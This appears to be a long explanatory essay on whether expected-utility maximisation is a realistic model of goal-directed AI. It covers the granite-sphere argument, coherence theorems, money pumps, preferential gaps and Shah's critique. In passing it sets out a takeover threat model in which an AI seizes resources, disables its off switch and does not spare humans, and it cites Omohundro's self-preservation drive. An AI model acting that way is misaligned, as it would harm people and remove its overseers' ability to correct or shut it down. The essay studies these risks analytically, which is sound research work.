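# Is expected-utility maximisation a realistic model of goal-directed AI? Single-goal maximisers, agents with many objectives, and the risk from each

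## The granite-sphere argument and the terms it uses

Expected-utility maximisation is a model of choice in which an agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. Economists use the model for people who choose under uncertainty. Writers on AI risk have used it for well over a decade to describe what a very capable AI system might be like. Their stock example is a machine that pursues one odd goal, usually making paperclips, without limit. They disagree about whether real AI systems will resemble that machine, and about how much of the case for danger still holds if they don't.

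Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, posted a version of the example on Twitter. He asked readers to suppose that an AI's "sole goal" is to maximise the number of granite spheres in its future light cone, the region of space and time that its actions could affect.

In 2022 DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, asked why people at MIRI still held up expected-utility maximisers as the model case of dangerous AI. DragonGod wrote quickly, professed to be unsure, and hoped for correction. Humans pursue goals and get a great deal done, the complaint went, yet they are not expected-utility maximisers. Nor did DragonGod know of any training method that selects for such agents. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, seemed more likely to leave a system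 with many influences on its choices, each active in some contexts and not in others. And the most capable systems of the day were not agents at all. (That last remark has dated. It fitted text predictors of the generation of OpenAI's GPT-3, and developers now train language models to carry out long tasks on their own.)

DragonGod objected to the argument but did not conclude that AI is safe. Systems that seek power may be more profitable and better at spreading themselves, and competition among many AI systems could gradually displace humans. Neither risk depends on utility functions. A bad argument for AI risk may reasonably make people doubt the risk, and work on maximisers takes time away from studying more likely routes to disaster.

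A commenter answered that this was unfair to the tweet. Bensinger's argument assumes only that an AI is goal-directed enough to fill the world with granite spheres and has nothing in it that rewards keeping humans around, which is a much weaker assumption than utility maximisation. The argument would work equally well for an AI with a thousand goals as alien as the spheres, and the commenter guessed that Bensinger would find that more realistic. Someone else in the discussion said that people who believe in the thousand goals should use them as the example, and admitted to using paperclips out of laziness.

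DragonGod conceded the point about what the tweet meant but maintained two claims that are not about utility functions: that an AI with many objectives would be far safer than one with a single simple objective, and that it would probably care about humans.

### The argument as premises

Without the granite, the argument has three premises:

1. The AI is much better than people at bringing about the outcomes it aims for.
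2. Human wellbeing is no part of those outcomes, and the outcomes do not depend on it.
3. Nothing else, in the AI's makeup or in its circumstances, gives it a reason to spare people.

Therefore the AI will take what people need in order to live, and they will not be able to stop it.

Instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, connects the premises to the conclusion. Making granite spheres takes rock, energy, machinery and time, and an AI can't make them if it has been switched off. The same is true of copper cubes. People occupy land, use energy and control the off switch, so an agent that values only spheres has reason to take the land and energy and disable the switch, even if it bears people no malice.

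The word "utility" is not in the list. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI, describes the risk similarly: AI systems that pursue goals very competently will probably be better than humans at getting what they aim for, so a mismatch between their goals and ours is a serious danger.

Expected utility enters the argument a stage earlier, as a reason to think that an advanced AI would pursue goals at all. AI Impacts lays out the reasoning in steps. Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent does best, whatever it cares about, by giving those things consistent numerical values and maximising the expected sum. An advanced AI is heavily optimised to make good choices, so it will tend to avoid options that are predictably worse by its own standards. It will therefore approximately maximise expected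 utility, closely enough that humans could not anticipate its lapses, and doing that is more or less the same as pursuing a goal.

Critics have attacked almost every step of the argument. *There are no coherence theorems* denies that the theorems people cite for the first step exist. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* disputes the last step, on the ground that any behaviour maximises some utility function. DragonGod's later essay *Is strong coherence anti-natural?* doubts that real systems would arrive at a single utility function. It holds that intelligent systems in the real world form decision-making habits triggered by context, rather than fixed final goals. Humans can program fixed goals into an algorithm in a simplified virtual environment, but nobody knows how to build a sophisticated intelligence by design.

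A reader could accept all these criticisms and still accept the three premises, given another reason to expect that capable AI will pursue goals. The most obvious reason is that people will build AI to pursue goals because such systems are useful. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* treats this as a separate argument to which its objections don't apply.

The two sides disagree least about the premise on capability, though DragonGod suspects that the task a system trains on may limit how generally capable it becomes. Playing noughts and crosses perfectly, for example, takes very little intelligence. The two sides disagree most about whether the AI's goals would leave people out. DragonGod expects an agent with many learned values to include people among them. Defenders of the argument answer that adding goals doesn't help humans unless one of the goals is about humans,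 and perhaps about them in the right way. Another premise is that nothing else protects people. DragonGod suggests that cooperation is advantageous and that AI systems might develop some form of morality for that reason. Another participant doubts that it is advantageous when one party is too strong for the other to enforce anything.

### Lotteries, utilities and 400 granite spheres

A *lottery*, in decision theory, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. The term covers any option with uncertain results, and a sure thing is just a lottery with one outcome at probability 1. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes and so records how strongly an agent favours each. If an option *a* leads to outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, and *u* is the utility function, then the *expected utility* of the option is

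EU(a) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

An *expected-utility maximiser* always picks the option for which this sum is highest, or behaves as if it did. Utilities have no natural unit. Doubling every utility, or adding seven to each, changes no choice, because only the relative spacing between utilities affects which option has the highest sum.

Suppose two agents want only granite spheres, and each must choose between a guaranteed 400 spheres and a 50% chance of 1,000, with none otherwise. The first agent's utility is linear, so *n* spheres have a utility of *n*. The second agent's utility is the square root of *n*, so each extra sphere adds less utility than the one before.

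| Utility of *n* spheres | 400 for sure | 50% chance of 1,000 | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *n* | 400 | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 | gamble |
| √*n* | √400 = 20 | 0.5 × √1,000 ≈ 15.8 | sure thing |

Both agents maximise expected utility. The square-root agent prefers any sure number above 250 to the gamble, since √250 is about 15.8, the same as the gamble's expected utility. For the linear agent, the threshold is 500. Knowing that an agent maximises expected utility is therefore little help in predicting how much risk it will take.

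The same arithmetic applies to choices about saving lives. In *On expected utility*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2022) discusses a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If utility is linear in lives, the gamble has the higher expected utility, because it saves ten lives in expectation rather than one. A reader commenting on *On expected utility, part 1*, the first essay in the series, pointed out that choosing the certain life is just as consistent with utility maximisation if saving the first person matters a great deal and each further person adds less.

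An agent's attitude to risk also affects how dangerous it is, though less than one might hope. Suppose the 400 spheres are what an AI can get by trading peacefully with humans, and the gamble is an attempt to seize all 1,000, with a 50% chance of success and nothing if it fails. The linear agent makes the attempt and the square-root agent does not. But the square-root agent holds back only because it might end up with no spheres, since neither agent gives any weight to human welfare. If the chance of success rises above about 63%, the square-root agent makes the attempt too. At 64%, for example, its expected utility is 0.64 × √1,000, or about 20.2, which beats the 20 it gets from trading. If success were certain, both agents would take the 1,000.

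### Computing expected utility, and behaving as if

Under the "as if" definition, an agent might hold a utility function internally, multiply it by probabilities and compare the sums, or it might merely make the choices that such a calculation would have picked. Often an observer works out the utilities afterwards, by finding numbers that fit what the agent does. Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 1* examines a claim of this looser kind, that people who are not making silly mistakes should act "as if" they were maximising expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the corresponding claim about artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI systems at least as cognitively capable as humans.

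A program can maximise expected utility without being a *consequentialist*. Here the word means an agent that chooses actions for their predicted effects on the world, and doesn't refer to the ethical theory of the same name. Suppose a programmer calculates the expected utility of every move in every position of a small game and stores the best moves in a table. The program looks up its position and plays the stored move. Its play maximises expected utility, but it calculates no utilities and predicts nothing, because the programmer did the consequentialist thinking in advance. Conversely, several consequentialists, each maximising its own utility function, may act together in ways that fit no single utility function.

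*Goal-directed* is weaker than any of this. A goal-directed agent reliably acts to make certain outcomes more likely across varied circumstances. Someone who takes the bus to work, cycles when the bus doesn't come and walks when the bicycle has a puncture is goal-directed about getting to work, but may still be muddled about what to do at the weekend. In a comment on *Contra strong coherence*, DragonGod dislikes using the word this broadly and hesitates to apply it even to human behaviour. DragonGod distinguishes choosing whichever action scores highest on one utility function from acting on heuristics built up by past reinforcement, and argues that the two lead to quite different predictions, especially in extreme situations. That worry about the word is fair, but the granite-sphere argument needs only the broad sense, together with enough competence to act on the goal at very large scale.

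*Multi-objective* is the most ambiguous of the terms. An agent that scores three points for each granite sphere and two for each copper cube has two goals in the ordinary sense, but it has one utility function, and it can maximise the expected value of that function just as an agent that only makes spheres can. DragonGod meant something stronger, an agent with several objectives that do not reduce to a single real-valued function. An agent could therefore have a thousand alien goals whether or not it maximises expected utility, which is partly why the thousand-goal reply did not end the argument.

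### What people mean by "EU maximization"

Some of the disagreement may be about shorthand. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing contributor to these debates, offered three things for which he might use "EU maximization" as a label:

- whatever theory of rational decision future philosophers end up accepting, which will presumably have some connection to expected utility, if only a historical one;
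- the way a superintelligence would decide once it is reflectively stable, meaning that it would not choose to change its own way of deciding after examining it;
- the way a very capable consequentialist AI would decide, even if it is not yet reflectively stable.

He then searched his own writing and found no case where he had done this. He thought he might be making the substitution silently when other people use the phrase. He asked for recent examples of anyone basing a claim about AI risk on expected-utility maximisation. DragonGod could offer only the Bensinger tweet, and conceded that it was not necessarily a fair example.

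The substitution matters because the mathematical model has properties that these three ideas lack. An expected utility is a weighted average, and an average cannot exceed all the numbers that go into it. So an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes. A parent with one sweet and two children may well prefer tossing a coin to handing the sweet to either child. A utility function can allow that preference only if it counts something besides who gets the sweet, such as the fairness of the toss. The theory future philosophers settle on might allow the parent's preference. The participant who raised this point suspected that the property influences people's intuitions about AI, but when asked for an example could only tentatively suggest the expectation that a powerful optimiser will settle on extreme solutions.

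The maximiser has also lasted as an example for practical reasons. Researchers have no comparably developed mathematics for agents that pursue goals but fall short of maximising expected utility. The economist Robert Aumann worked out a version of utility theory without completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them, but in his version the utility function is no longer unique. One participant defended the maximiser as a simplification that makes the problem easier. It may come close to being reflectively stable, which would let researchers predict what it does after it gains the power to rewrite itself, and nobody knows how to make even this simplified agent safe. By this argument, researchers who move to a wider and messier class of agents have less to reason from, unless somebody can say what those agents have in common.

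## How coherence arguments try to derive expected-utility maximisation

Coherence arguments are meant to establish something close to the claim that every capable agent must be an expected-utility maximiser. If that claim were true, nobody would need to defend the maximiser as a convenient simplification. The arguments combine a theorem from 1940s economics with a story about traders who drain an agent of its money, and most of the dispute is about how the two are connected.

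### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern began with preferences between lotteries and worked towards utilities. In the usual notation, X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y, or X ≻ Y, if X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. It is indifferent if both hold. The expression pX + (1−p)Z stands for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. Four axioms apply to all lotteries X, Y and Z:

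- *Completeness*: X ≽ Y, or Y ≽ X, or both. Someone choosing between a job in Leeds and a job in Lisbon either prefers one of them or rates them exactly equal.
- *Transitivity*: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, likes tea at least as much as water.
- *Independence*: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers a week in the mountains to a week at the beach also prefers a 10% chance of the mountains to a 10% chance of the beach, if the other 90% is the same in both raffles.
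- *Continuity*: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. Someone who prefers £20 to £10, and £10 to death, will cross a quiet road to collect the £20 instead of the £10, but won't run across a motorway for it.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

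An observer can work out an agent's utilities from its choices. In the granite example, the agent's utility was the square root of the number of spheres. An observer who doesn't know this can give zero spheres a utility of 0 and 1,000 spheres a utility of 1, then offer the agent a choice between 400 spheres for sure and a gamble with probability p of 1,000 spheres and otherwise none. As p rises from zero, the agent switches to the gamble at about 0.63, so 400 spheres have a utility of about 0.63. Completeness means that the agent can compare the two options at every value of p. Continuity means that it prefers the sure 400 at some values and the gamble at others, so there is a switching point. Independence allows the observer to replace "400 spheres" with its equivalent gamble inside any larger lottery, which reduces every lottery to a single chance of 1,000 spheres. Transitivity ensures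 that the agent ranks the original lotteries in the same order as the reduced ones.

If an agent breaks one of the axioms, its preferences can't be represented as maximising expected utility, but the theorem alone doesn't show that the agent loses anything as a result.

### A money pump with prices

Coherence arguments use money pumps to show how an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) describes a shopper who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose the shopper starts with an apple and £1, and would pay a penny to swap any fruit for one they prefer.

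| Trade | Fruit afterwards | Money afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay 1p to swap the apple for a quince | quince | 99p |
| Pay 1p to swap the quince for a pear | pear | 98p |
| Pay 1p to swap the pear for an apple | apple | 97p |

The shopper wanted every one of these trades, and now has an apple again but 3p less. After 33 rounds of trades, the shopper has a penny left. The money could have bought fruit, and the shopper prefers any fruit to nothing, so this is a loss by the shopper's own standards, not just the trader's.

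### From self-improvement to exploitation

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that self-improvement makes AI systems converge on the kind of agent that von Neumann's economics describes. In a talk from the same year on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2007), he reasoned that any system that can improve itself will try to remove its irrationalities and its vulnerabilities to loss or even death, whether it started out as a neural network, a theorem prover or the product of an evolutionary algorithm. He argued that each repair brings the system closer to the textbook rational agent.

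Omohundro (2008) concluded in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI with harmless goals may still do harm, because advanced systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One is a tendency to clarify their own goals and represent them as a utility function. The 2007 paper lists four more: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

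Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the argument less dependent on self-modification. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019), he described a large family of theorems with the same conclusion. If an agent avoids defeating itself in a particular way, such as paying someone a cent to throw a switch and then another cent to throw it back, an observer can treat it as having a corresponding kind of consistency. Together, these kinds of consistency amount to having probabilities and utilities. He granted that rival theories of choice exist, but said that none has nearly as many separate results supporting it.

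Bales turned this into an argument with premises that people can check:

1. An agent that violates any of the four axioms is exploitable: somebody could offer it a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
2. Artificial general intelligence will not be exploitable in this way.

It follows that such an AI will satisfy the axioms and so, by the theorem, will behave as if it were maximising expected utility. Bales also doubts that knowing this would help anyone predict what the AI will do. He supports the second premise by arguing that developers will work hard to make these systems competent, the market will favour the more competent ones, and AI will itself help to train better AI. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these efforts should tend to remove exploitability. His argument doesn't depend on AI systems rewriting themselves, which he isn't sure they would do.

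### What the theorems assume

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the first premise in *There are no coherence theorems*. He calls a strategy *dominated* if some other available strategy is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. People who write about AI risk often claim there are theorems showing that any agent who can't be represented as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found no such result among them.

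| Result | Assumption | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences satisfy the four axioms | The agent maximises expected utility, taking the probabilities as given |
| Savage | Preferences satisfy a similar set of axioms | The agent maximises expected utility, with probabilities that also come from its preferences |
| Dutch book arguments | The agent bets in line with its degrees of belief | Someone can sell it bets that guarantee a loss if those beliefs break the rules of probability |
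| Cox | Degrees of belief satisfy certain axioms | They have the same structure as probabilities |
| Complete class | Preferences are complete and transitive | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities, none of them zero |

Savage's theorem has the same gap as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, because neither theorem involves dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve a sure loss, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, so an agent could have coherent probabilities and still have cyclic preferences among fruits.

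The complete class theorem comes closest to deriving expected-utility maximisation. A policy is a rule for what to do given what one observes. Suppose an agent rates carrying a good umbrella at 6 if it rains and 4 if it doesn't, carrying a leaky one at 5 and 3, and carrying none at 0 and 10. The leaky umbrella is dominated, because the good one is better in either weather, so no probability of rain makes it the best choice. The good umbrella has the highest expected utility if the chance of rain is at least a half, and carrying none does if the chance is a half or less. So the policies that aren't dominated are exactly those that maximise expected utility for some assignment of probabilities.

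The theorem assumes that the agent already has the ratings, so it isn't quite the result that Yudkowsky needs. Its proof treats each policy as a list of numbers, one for each possible circumstance. If the agent's preferences are incomplete, no single list represents a policy.

Thornley traces the mistake to Omohundro's 2007 paper, which claims to derive the expected-utility theorem from an absence of vulnerabilities. Omohundro never argues for completeness, and as a result he wrongly treats a ban on cycles as equivalent to transitivity. The shopper's pump rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but it doesn't show that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Omohundro also leaves out continuity.

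### Indifference and preferential gaps

Completeness can seem too trivial to need an argument, because an agent offered two options has to do something. On this view, an agent that always takes the first option prefers it, and an agent that sometimes takes each must be indifferent between them.

*There are no coherence theorems* answers that there are two ways to lack a preference, and that a small improvement to one option distinguishes them. The first is indifference, where any improvement to either option settles the choice. Someone offered two pots of ten dollars each doesn't care which they get, but if one pot gains a dollar, they will take that one. The second is a preferential gap, where a small improvement may not settle the choice. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. A person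 could toss a coin in either case, so an observer can't tell from a single decision whether the person is indifferent or has a preferential gap.

Completeness rules out preferential gaps. An agent with even one such gap cannot be an expected-utility maximiser. If the egg and the album had equal utilities, the agent would prefer whichever came with the extra dollar, and if they had unequal utilities, it would already prefer one to the other.

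### The tree with A, A-minus and B

In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump aimed at agents with preferential gaps. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A− the egg minus a dollar. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. At node 1 it can take A or go on to node 2, where it can take B or A−. It knows all this from the start.

| Choice at node 1 | Choice at node 2 | Result |
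| --- | --- | --- |
| Take A | none | A |
| Carry on | Take B | B |
| Carry on | Take A− | A−, when A was available |

Carrying on is acceptable to the agent, since it doesn't prefer A to B. Taking A− at node 2 is acceptable too, since it doesn't prefer B to A−. But an agent that does both ends up a dollar worse off than if it had taken A.

Unlike the shopper with the fruit, who wanted every trade, this agent merely has no objection to the two steps that leave it worse off. Thornley proposes that it avoid the loss by never choosing an option it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. An agent that turned down A at node 1 will therefore take B at node 2. This goes against none of its preferences, because it didn't prefer A− to B.

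Thornley has a short proof that in other trees, too, the policy never forces the agent to take something it likes less, given that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can work out its later choices before it makes its earlier ones. Suppose the agent turned down X and now faces Y and Z. The policy could hurt the agent only if it ruled out Y for being worse than X and left Z, which is even worse than Y. Then both Y and Z are worse than X, so an agent that saw this coming would have taken X.

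Under John Wentworth's alternative policy, an agent with incomplete preferences trades only for something strictly better than what it has. This blocks Chang's pump, but it can also make the agent miss an improvement. Suppose the agent holds A and can swap it for B, and then B for a slightly improved A. It refuses the first swap because B isn't better than A, so it never gets the improved A.

Thornley's objection affects more than one axiom. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the most careful defence of the axioms along these lines, says in a footnote that his money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Without that assumption, those arguments fail, at least in the form he gives them.

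### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Gustafsson agrees that the tree above does not force the agent into a loss, but he has another pump that does. According to the summary in *There are no coherence theorems*, it depends on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on branches of the tree that the agent can no longer reach. So taking A− at node 2 can't be irrational, because A is no longer available and the agent doesn't prefer B to A−. But passing up A and then taking A− is an irrational sequence, since it leaves the agent worse off than it had to be. Gustafsson holds that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice, so the irrational choice must be passing up A at node 1. He concludes that an agent must always take A when the alternative is a later choice between A− and B, and he uses this requirement to build a tree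 in which incomplete preferences force the agent to lose.

Thornley replies that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI depends on a prediction that advanced AI systems will ignore branches they have left behind. An AI that remembered the options it had turned down and followed the policy would be a counterexample, and it would have a good reason to behave that way.

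A commenter thought the requirement odd even as a standard of rationality. Suppose a person with no preference between apples and bananas can take a banana now or choose later between an apple and a slightly worse banana. Under Gustafsson's rule, they must take the banana now, because waiting brings a risk of the worse banana and no compensating advantage. That would make sense if the apple and the good banana were exactly equal in value, since even a tiny risk would then break the tie. But with a preferential gap they aren't exactly equal, so a tiny risk needn't settle the choice, and the person can wait and then take the apple.

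### Replies from the comments

Many of the commenters on *There are no coherence theorems* disliked the title. One said that by the same method he could write a post called "There are no voting impossibility theorems". Another offered a small theorem. Let A(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from world x to world y, and suppose that no round trip earns a trader a profit. If A(x, y) and A(y, z) are both positive, then A(z, x) must be negative, because otherwise a trader could profit by taking the agent from x to y to z and back to x. This theorem does start from the absence of money pumps, but it rules out only cycles, and it tacitly assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every swap. The commenter accepted that there are no coherence theorems on Thornley's definition, though he found the definition strange.

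Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing step. Whenever an agent could not compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him complete a cycle, assuming that an agent with no preference wouldn't object. Someone replied that an indifferent agent wouldn't object, but an agent with a gap in its preferences might well refuse. Yudkowsky also complained that one could "refute" any coherence theorem by pointing to a rock, which has no preferences and which nobody can exploit. Thornley answered that a rock fits the theorem as something indifferent between all options, whereas the agents he has in mind can be as powerful as anyone likes and still have gaps.

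Charlie Steiner, another commenter, argued that the policy restricts Thornley's agent more as it makes more choices, until its behaviour could be that of an agent with complete preferences. Thornley's agent has gaps in its preferences and remembers its past choices. Once it has turned down B for A, the policy makes it treat A as better than B−, a slightly worse version of B. Thornley accepts that the agent would reach that point after a wide enough variety of decisions, but says that this might take a very long time or never happen. After one choice between A and B, the agent can still lack a preference between A and B, and between A and an improved B.

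Another commenter found a case where the policy gives an absurd result. An agent turns down X for a lottery that is clearly better than X, but wins a poor prize. It then gets the chance to swap the prize for something better, though slightly worse than X. The original policy forbids the swap. Thornley amended it to apply only where no uncertainty has resolved since the agent turned down the earlier option. An agent following the amended policy can still end up with less than it turned down, but because of bad luck rather than a defect in its preferences.

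Transitivity caused Thornley more trouble. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it may take C, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, which it could have had for nothing. If it knows about the later offers, it can see that choosing C means ending up with A minus 2p, so it takes A at once, and would even pay a penny to do so. Without the later offers, it might have chosen C. So it will pay a penny to avoid a branch that has extra options, which the commenter thought was close enough to exploitation to justify keeping transitivity. Thornley was inclined to call this behaviour irrational, though not dominated. He also said he had become less convinced that an advanced AI would know its trades in advance. If it doesn't, there may be some reason to expect its preferences to be transitive.

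Lack of foresight doesn't rescue the argument for completeness in the same way. An agent with complete preferences can also lose out because of a mistaken forecast. It may pass up A because it expects something better at node 2, then find only two worse versions of A there.

Critics also asked for a realistic example of a very intelligent and economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and isn't simply badly made. One participant suggested a system for which fully ranking all possible trades would take too much computation, one that has learned human preferences, including their gaps, or one trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. Thornley thought that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can may well get something very close to an expected-utility maximiser. He was mainly opposing the idea that a powerful agent that doesn't start out as one will have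 to become one.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* later made the case for gaps more formally, setting out a choice rule for agents with incomplete preferences. There may also be a weaker theorem to replace the missing one. A commenter conjectured that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences behaves as if it picked a utility function at random before the game began and followed it to the end. The agent prefers A to B if every function it could have picked ranks A higher, and it has a gap where the functions disagree. Thornley thought that this roughly matched a published result. If so, an agent that avoids losses can be described by a set of utility functions, and something else would have to reduce the set to one.

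Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds for his purposes, though he says he can't treat the question adequately in his paper. He wants to model how an AI behaves, not to find out whether it decides by maximising expected utility, and by a preference he means only a disposition to choose. Steiner's point about memory shows why that might matter, since an agent can have gaps in its internal preferences but show few of them in its behaviour.

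### Continuity and the one-penny payment

Even with completeness granted, Bales thinks the first premise fails, because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The nearest thing, which he takes from Gustafsson, runs as follows. Suppose that an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and that C is so bad that the agent would rather have B for certain than accept any gamble between A and C, however unlikely C is. Let A− be A minus a penny, and suppose that the agent still prefers A− to B. Then

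A ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ pA + (1−p)C for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

An agent that faces a 10% risk of C, and otherwise gets A, will therefore pay a penny to remove the risk. It will pay the same penny to remove a risk of 1%, 0.1%, or any smaller chance above zero. That may be peculiar, but each penny does remove a risk. Bales calls this *quasi-exploitability* because the agent has no guaranteed loss.

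A capable AI would not obviously avoid it either. Bales imagines an AI whose designers want it to promote wellbeing, and which counts suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer. If infinitely many people might suffer, the AI could assign that outcome infinite disvalue and pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it, however small. A swindler could try to exploit this by promising an infinite benefit in return for £100. But the AI would have to compare this offer with other ways of spending £100 in pursuit of infinite benefits, and because the swindler is probably lying, one of those is likely to be better.

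This gap is smaller than the one Thornley found. Mathematicians have models of choice that do without continuity, and some that also do without completeness, although Bales worries that such permissive models might predict very little. A modeller could also assume continuity to keep the mathematics simple, which seems reasonable as long as nobody then claims that the threat of exploitation proved it.

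### Would an advanced AI avoid every exploitation?

The second premise was that AI will not be exploitable. Bales first offers some evidence against it, which he admits is only suggestive. Companies face ruthless competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The board as a whole then has cyclic preferences, like the shopper with the fruit, yet companies with such boards survive. Democracies can do something similar when one government replaces another. Bales also cites research in which many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. More intelligence may bring finer distinctions and more complicated preferences, which create more opportunities to be inconsistent.

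In his main argument, Bales weighs benefits against drawbacks. A vulnerability that no one exploits does little harm. To run a money pump, someone has to know the AI's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the goods to trade. If the AI's weakness concerns a rare mineral, for example, they need a supply of it. People who want to exploit others usually have easier methods, such as lies, threats or better information about the stock market, and these work just as well on an agent that satisfies all four axioms. However, Bales notes that an AI with access to another AI's source code might find the other's inconsistencies much more easily than a human could.

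Becoming fully consistent also takes effort that an agent could put into other things, such as understanding the stock market. Exact maximisation is computationally intractable when an agent describes the world in enough detail, and an agent that merely behaves as if it were maximising must still have solved the same problem. And an AI that designs its own successor may not want a consistent one. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that keeps the first two preferences but prefers A to C. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, which the first AI considers a change for the worse.

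Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits, though he gives no figures. His argument counts only against complete immunity, so an AI could still approximate an expected-utility maximiser, especially in situations it meets often or where exploitation is a serious risk. Such an AI might be consistent in nearly all its dealings with people, leaving them few lapses to exploit for profit or rely on for protection.

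### A pressure towards coherence

Coherence arguments still support a tendency towards consistency. Other things being equal, an agent that loses by its inconsistencies has a reason to remove them, and so do the people who built it. AI Impacts lists four conditions for an agent to act on that reason without outside help. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if the problem lies in how all its preferences fit together. The likely losses must be big enough to deserve its attention. It must respond to them by becoming consistent and not, say, by deciding that losing money is fine because each of the trades was good. And it must be able to change its own preferences. AI Impacts thinks the resulting pressure is real, but no one knows how strong it is, and it may often be too weak to matter.

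The pressure is also stronger on some agents than on others. An agent with cyclic preferences that trades every day with clever strangers may meet all those conditions, and its preferences probably won't stay cyclic for long. An agent that departs from the axioms only in having a preferential gap has much less reason to change, since it can avoid Chang's pump by remembering what it has already turned down.

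## What a utility function does and does not predict about behaviour

Even if the coherence argument shows that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility, Bales argues that this is worth knowing only if it helps people predict what those systems will do. He therefore adds a third premise, that it does help, which he calls informativeness. He rejects this premise because any behaviour maximises some utility function, so the conclusion as it stands predicts nothing.

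### The twitching robot

AI safety researchers usually know this point from Rohin Shah's 2018 essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the agent's next action. Take any agent, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 if not.

If a utility function gives an agent's actual behaviour a score of 1 at every step, and no other behaviour could score more, the agent is a perfect utility maximiser. Such a function exists for a robot that lies on the floor twitching, and for an agent that always takes the option labelled "A". Neither seems to have a goal, and no trader can exploit either of them.

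The construction needs a small change if the agent's behaviour can stop it from operating early. Suppose the robot habitually twitches at each of ten steps, but the third twitch will shake it off a desk and break it. It would score 3 by twitching as usual and 9 by keeping still only at the third step, so its habit doesn't maximise its score. Giving it nothing for any step after its first departure from habit fixes this, because keeping still at the third step would then score 2, which is less than the 3 it gets by twitching.

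Even the fruit shopper's round trip of losing trades fits some utility function. In Bales's version, an observer can say that the agent valued a banana more than an apple at time 1, a carrot more than a banana at time 2, and an apple more than a carrot at time 3. On that reading, the agent got what it wanted at every stage. Katja Grace of AI Impacts gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller wanted a few days in Paris, so the airline has not run a money pump.

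Shah thinks of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. If an agent's choices among ten outcomes are transitive, a ranked list of the ten can replace all 45 pairwise comparisons. There are infinitely many lotteries over the same ten outcomes, but if the agent satisfies the axioms, ten numbers are enough to describe its choices among all of them. The axioms don't restrict what those numbers are. In a world without chance, where an AI could foresee everything, the theorem would amount to little more than transitivity. If AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous there too, but it would be very odd if transitivity alone implied that an AI will kill everyone.

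Shah still expects people to build goal-directed systems, but because of facts about people and training, which no theorem about preferences can supply.

### World states and histories

A granite-sphere maximiser has a *world-state utility*, which depends only on how many spheres there are, not on what the maximiser did to make them. Shah's function scores actions, so it is a utility over *histories*, meaning whole sequences of states and actions.

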